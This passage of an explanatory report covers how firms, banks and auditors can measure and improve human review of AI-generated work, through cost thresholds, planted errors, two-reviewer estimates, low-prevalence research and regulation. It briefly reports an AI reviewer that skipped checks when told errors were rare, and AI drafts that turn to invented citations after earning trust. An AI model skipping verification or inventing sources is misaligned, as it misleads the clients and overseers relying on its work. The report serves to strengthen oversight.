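| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students | Six legal tasks | No | Not measured | Productivity up 50% to 130% on five tasks |
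| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 law students | Answer questions about complaints | No; lawyers had approved the summaries | Not measured | 30% less with highlighting |
| Wiles and colleagues | Finance and HR managers | Review five documents | Yes | In one group, about 44% ("AI tool") or 37% ("AI employee") | 20-minute limit |
| Choi and Xie | Accountants; records of 79 companies | Classify transactions | No | Not measured | Not randomised |

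Students are cheaper to recruit than practising lawyers. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that a similar trial with lawyers would need around 100 of them for three hours each, which the team could not afford. He considers law students good stand-ins for first- and second-year associates, but expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI because they are better at judging whether work is good.

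Experience seems likely to help reviewers catch conceptual errors, which audit managers caught more often than seniors did. It should matter less for finding a date in a file, which a careful student can do as well as anyone.

Working conditions can matter more than experience. The Los Angeles students who worked without AI caught eight of 11 serious defects, while the court caught none of the six in its random sample. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case. They were also much more willing to reject cases, including about 18% of those with no serious defect. An AI assistant might help court staff more than it helped the students, since staff have less time and miss more. But staff who have four minutes and trust the assistant might also accept more of its mistakes.

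The students used the assistant for only one session, which may have been too short for them to start trusting it too much. In Cymek's experiment with a robot inspector, people missed defects after the robot's marks had been consistently correct. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether the same thing happens there.

People who have caught AI errors may be more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students, who rated how often they checked AI citations by hand. Those who had seen several invented citations averaged 4.2 out of 5, and those who had never seen one averaged 2.8. The survey cannot show which came first, because students who check more citations also find more fake ones.

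The models in these trials are also well behind the best ones now available. Current tools may therefore bring larger gains in speed and quality than the trials measured, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of the tools' errors, since people are worse at finding errors they rarely see. A reviewer in the Los Angeles trial met a wrong recommendation about once in every 13 requirements. If the assistant were wrong only once in 500, a reviewer could go through dozens of cases without seeing a mistake, and might have stopped looking by the time one appeared.

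## Setting up a review of AI work and measuring it

A firm or bank that wants its staff to review AI output usually starts by writing a policy. Williams argues that legal institutions have written policies instead of finding out how often the tools fail. The New York court rules, bar reports and training materials that Williams studied repeatedly call for error rates. One course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide for legal aid organisations tells them to define their own. Since nobody has the figures, the same documents prescribe policies, training, small trials and careful human review.

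According to Williams, these measures look like diligence but don't supply the missing evidence. For example, approval by the New York courts' technology division means only that an AI tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. Trials by individual firms stay private, use whatever documents were at hand and soon go out of date.

Procedures are still worth having. A rule to look up every citation makes sense at almost any error rate, because a lookup takes minutes and one invented case can bring sanctions. A firm that has just bought a tool can learn the tool's error rate only by checking its output, so the firm needs a procedure before it has that evidence. Procedures also set out who checks what, though someone has to enforce them, as the Texas firm's ignored policy showed. But a firm can follow all its procedures and still not know what share of errors its reviewers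 catch.

### Deciding what to check

The firm should first sort its tasks by the harm an error would do and the cost of verifying the work. A simple rule shows when a full check pays for itself:

break-even error rate = cost of checking / cost of an error that gets through

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which checking every figure in a short financial brief takes 27 minutes and fixing a wrong figure takes ten hours. Checking saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contain an error, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold doubles to 9%. The calculation also has to include harm to other people, such as a client who loses a case.

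A firm that doesn't know a tool's error rate should guess high. Lijo models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error. If the firm assumes a tenth of the real error rate, it loses up to 33.5 minutes a task, mostly because of errors that get through. If it assumes ten times the real rate, it loses about seven minutes to unnecessary checking.

The table gives examples of how a firm might treat different tasks.

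| | Cheap to verify | Costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small harm | Notes of an internal meeting: check a sample | Survey of market trends for discussion: verify only what goes into later work |
| Great harm | Account numbers on payments, citations in a brief: check every one | Search for controlling authority: have a person do it independently |

A tool's accuracy alone does not determine how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system's likely errors were easier to pick out in advance.

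### Reviewers, time, sources and records

A competent reviewer knows which test would expose a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI system that wrote code. They felt confident, but their generic checks missed defects that produced no visible failure. A generic check of a loan file would confirm that every section has an entry. A better check would recalculate the borrower's debt payments from the bank statements.

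Managers also need to allow a realistic time to review each item and limit the number of items each reviewer gets accordingly. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. At that pace, one person can review fewer than four attempts in a seven-hour day, however quickly the system produces them.

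Requiring a source for each claim makes checking faster, and the assistant that helped students in the Los Angeles debt cases supplied such sources. But before adopting any new display, a firm should test whether it makes reviewers more accurate, rather than rely on speed or staff opinion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the AI system's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

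If reviewers can check only part of a long draft, they should choose passages at random rather than read only the opening. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model can produce correct legal analysis and then start inventing cases, after the accurate part has won the lawyer's trust. The evidence is a calculation on a highly simplified model, not a study of real briefs, but choosing passages at random takes almost no extra effort.

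Finally, the reviewer should record which claims they checked against which sources, what errors they found and how serious they were. A note that someone "reviewed" the draft is much less useful. The record should also include the prompt, the input documents and the version of the AI model. Williams points out that a court investigating a faulty filing may need to reconstruct these. The firm can also use the record to calculate error rates for each task and model version.

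### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The most direct way to measure a review is to plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who catches 11 of 20 has a detection rate of 55%, but with only 20 errors, the true rate could be from about 32% to 77% at 95% confidence. If the reviewer caught 55 of 100, the range would narrow to about 45% to 65%. A firm can build up to 100 by planting a few errors each week.

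The firm can then estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewer who caught 11 of 20 seeded errors also found 12 real ones. At a detection rate of 55%, the work probably contained about 22 real errors (12 / 0.55), so about 10 remain. Using the two ends of the detection rate's range instead gives estimates of 4 and 26 remaining errors.

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of travellers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

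The seeded errors need to resemble those the AI system makes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests either altering correct AI output or reusing past AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but the firm needs a stock of them and can't produce new ones on demand.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all cases where Litvak had deleted information.

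People may not share LLM judges' particular difficulty with omissions, but they can still miss most of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors.

An error planted to test the reviewer must not reach a client or a court if the reviewer misses it. Someone else should keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the work goes out. For court filings and payments, it is safer to plant errors only in a copy.

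### Estimating missed errors from two reviews

A firm can also estimate missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same work separately. The firm multiplies the two reviewers' error counts and divides by the number of errors both found, the same formula used to compare two searches for authorities. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so they probably missed 4.

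The formula works because each reviewer's findings can be used to estimate the share of errors the other catches. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the 10 they found imply a total of 20.

But this assumes that an error one reviewer found was no easier or harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the work contains ten more errors that neither reviewer could find because both used the same incomplete file. The three counts stay the same, so the formula still gives 20 errors and 4 missed, when the true figures are 30 and 14. Even if the reviewers could find every error, some would be easy for both and others hard for both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

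The reviewers also have to work without seeing each other's marks. If the second reviewer copied the first, the overlap would be complete and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed errors.

Small counts make the result unstable too. With 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total rises to 24 and the number missed to 7, so a firm should combine many documents of the same kind and treat the result as a rough minimum. The method's advantage over seeding is that it uses errors the AI system really made.

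### Acceptance rates and review times

Managers often prefer figures that their software already collects, such as the share of AI drafts that reviewers accept unchanged. The New York guide for legal aid organisations recommends tracking this acceptance rate, but as Williams warns, a high acceptance rate is as ambiguous as a low rejection rate. Seeded errors help managers interpret it. If reviewers accept 98% of drafts, the drafts are probably good if the reviewers also catch 90% of the seeded errors, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality if they catch only 20%.

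Review times are ambiguous for a similar reason. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who compared only their review times would prefer the second analyst.

Lijo suggests measuring the time saved together with the extra errors in the finished work. To count the errors, someone audits a sample of work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. The firm can then calculate how cheap an error has to be for the tool to pay:

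break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 averaged 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. Using GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes per task but added 0.139 wrong answers, so it saved time overall only if dealing with a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes. Most wrong answers given to a client would take longer than that.

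### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Most of this research uses pictures, but *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found the same effect in office work. Participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and either 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails.

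Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say nothing was there, but they did not become reliably worse at telling a target from something harmless. The shift was larger when they learned after each item whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that nothing had been there. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

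Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses of attention. This explanation suggests remedies such as shorter review sessions, while the other suggests changing what reviewers expect to find.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. In Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51.1% of those cells on average, and the majority vote of a panel missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a cell than to find it, most of the panel will usually miss it too. A firm should therefore look again whenever even one reviewer objects, and accept more false alarms.

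Seeded errors can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had people search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays, and mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained it. After each extra display, participants saw where the letter was. They then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But when people searched for two different letters and the extra displays contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. In an audit file, planting only wrong totals might teach reviewers to look only for wrong totals.

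Other results are less encouraging. Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when they got feedback on images in which half the cells were cancerous, instead of a fifth. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test images did not detect more cancers than having two people read each scan.

### What happens as AI output improves

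Better AI output makes errors rarer, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. The finished work can still improve. Applying Wolfe's miss rates to 1,000 items gives:

| Share of items with an error | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The number of errors present falls by a factor of 50, but the number left after review falls by a factor of only about 12. The reviewer's work changes more, from reading about two items for every error caught to reading about 143. This will tempt managers to cut the review and reviewers to skim.

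Paying reviewers for accuracy also becomes less effective as AI systems make fewer errors. Yin and colleagues build on work by Bastani and Cachon to show why. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 for each correct item. If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, catching every error instead of none earns the reviewer an extra 10 cents an item. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, the reviewer earns only an extra tenth of a cent an item.

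Seeded errors restore the reviewer's incentive to check carefully. If 5% of items contain a seeded error and the reviewer earns $2 for each one caught, careful checking is worth an average of 10 cents an item, however good the AI system is. This assumes that reviewers respond mainly to money and can't tell seeded items from ordinary work.

AI reviewers can also check less when they are told that errors are rare. Lijo had an AI model check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after the review. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The experiment used only one reviewer model and included the costs of checking in its instructions, but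 it is a good reason not to tell an AI reviewer about the drafting system's past accuracy.

A firm may eventually have enough evidence to stop checking some tasks in full. In Lijo's example with a break-even rate of 4.5%, that would take about 67 checked briefs with no errors. The firm should still keep planting errors and auditing a random sample afterwards, because a new model or a new type of document could raise the error rate.

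### What regulators expect

Financial regulators have mostly relied on existing duties of supervision and have not set a detection rate for people who review AI work. In the United States, an audit partner has the same responsibility for supervision under AS 1201 whether or not the team used AI. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted, and the SEC approved, amendments on using technology to analyse electronic data. These apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies they will first apply to audits of 2026 accounts. The amendments cover matters such as whether the data are reliable, but not how well an auditor checks a memo written by AI.

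The UK's FRC published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. At the same time, it reported that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Williams's complaint about the legal profession therefore applies to auditors too.

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that in July the regulators were still planning to ask for public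 comments on both.

A bank that uses generative AI to prepare loan files therefore can't use that guidance to decide how much review is enough. It still has to meet the general standards for loan files and credit review.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about human review. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy count as high-risk, but a law firm's drafting tool normally would not.

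These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. Article 14 sets no minimum number of wrong recommendations that an overseer has to catch. A bank could use the extra time to measure how many its staff catch, by planting wrong credit recommendations among real ones and counting how many are overridden.
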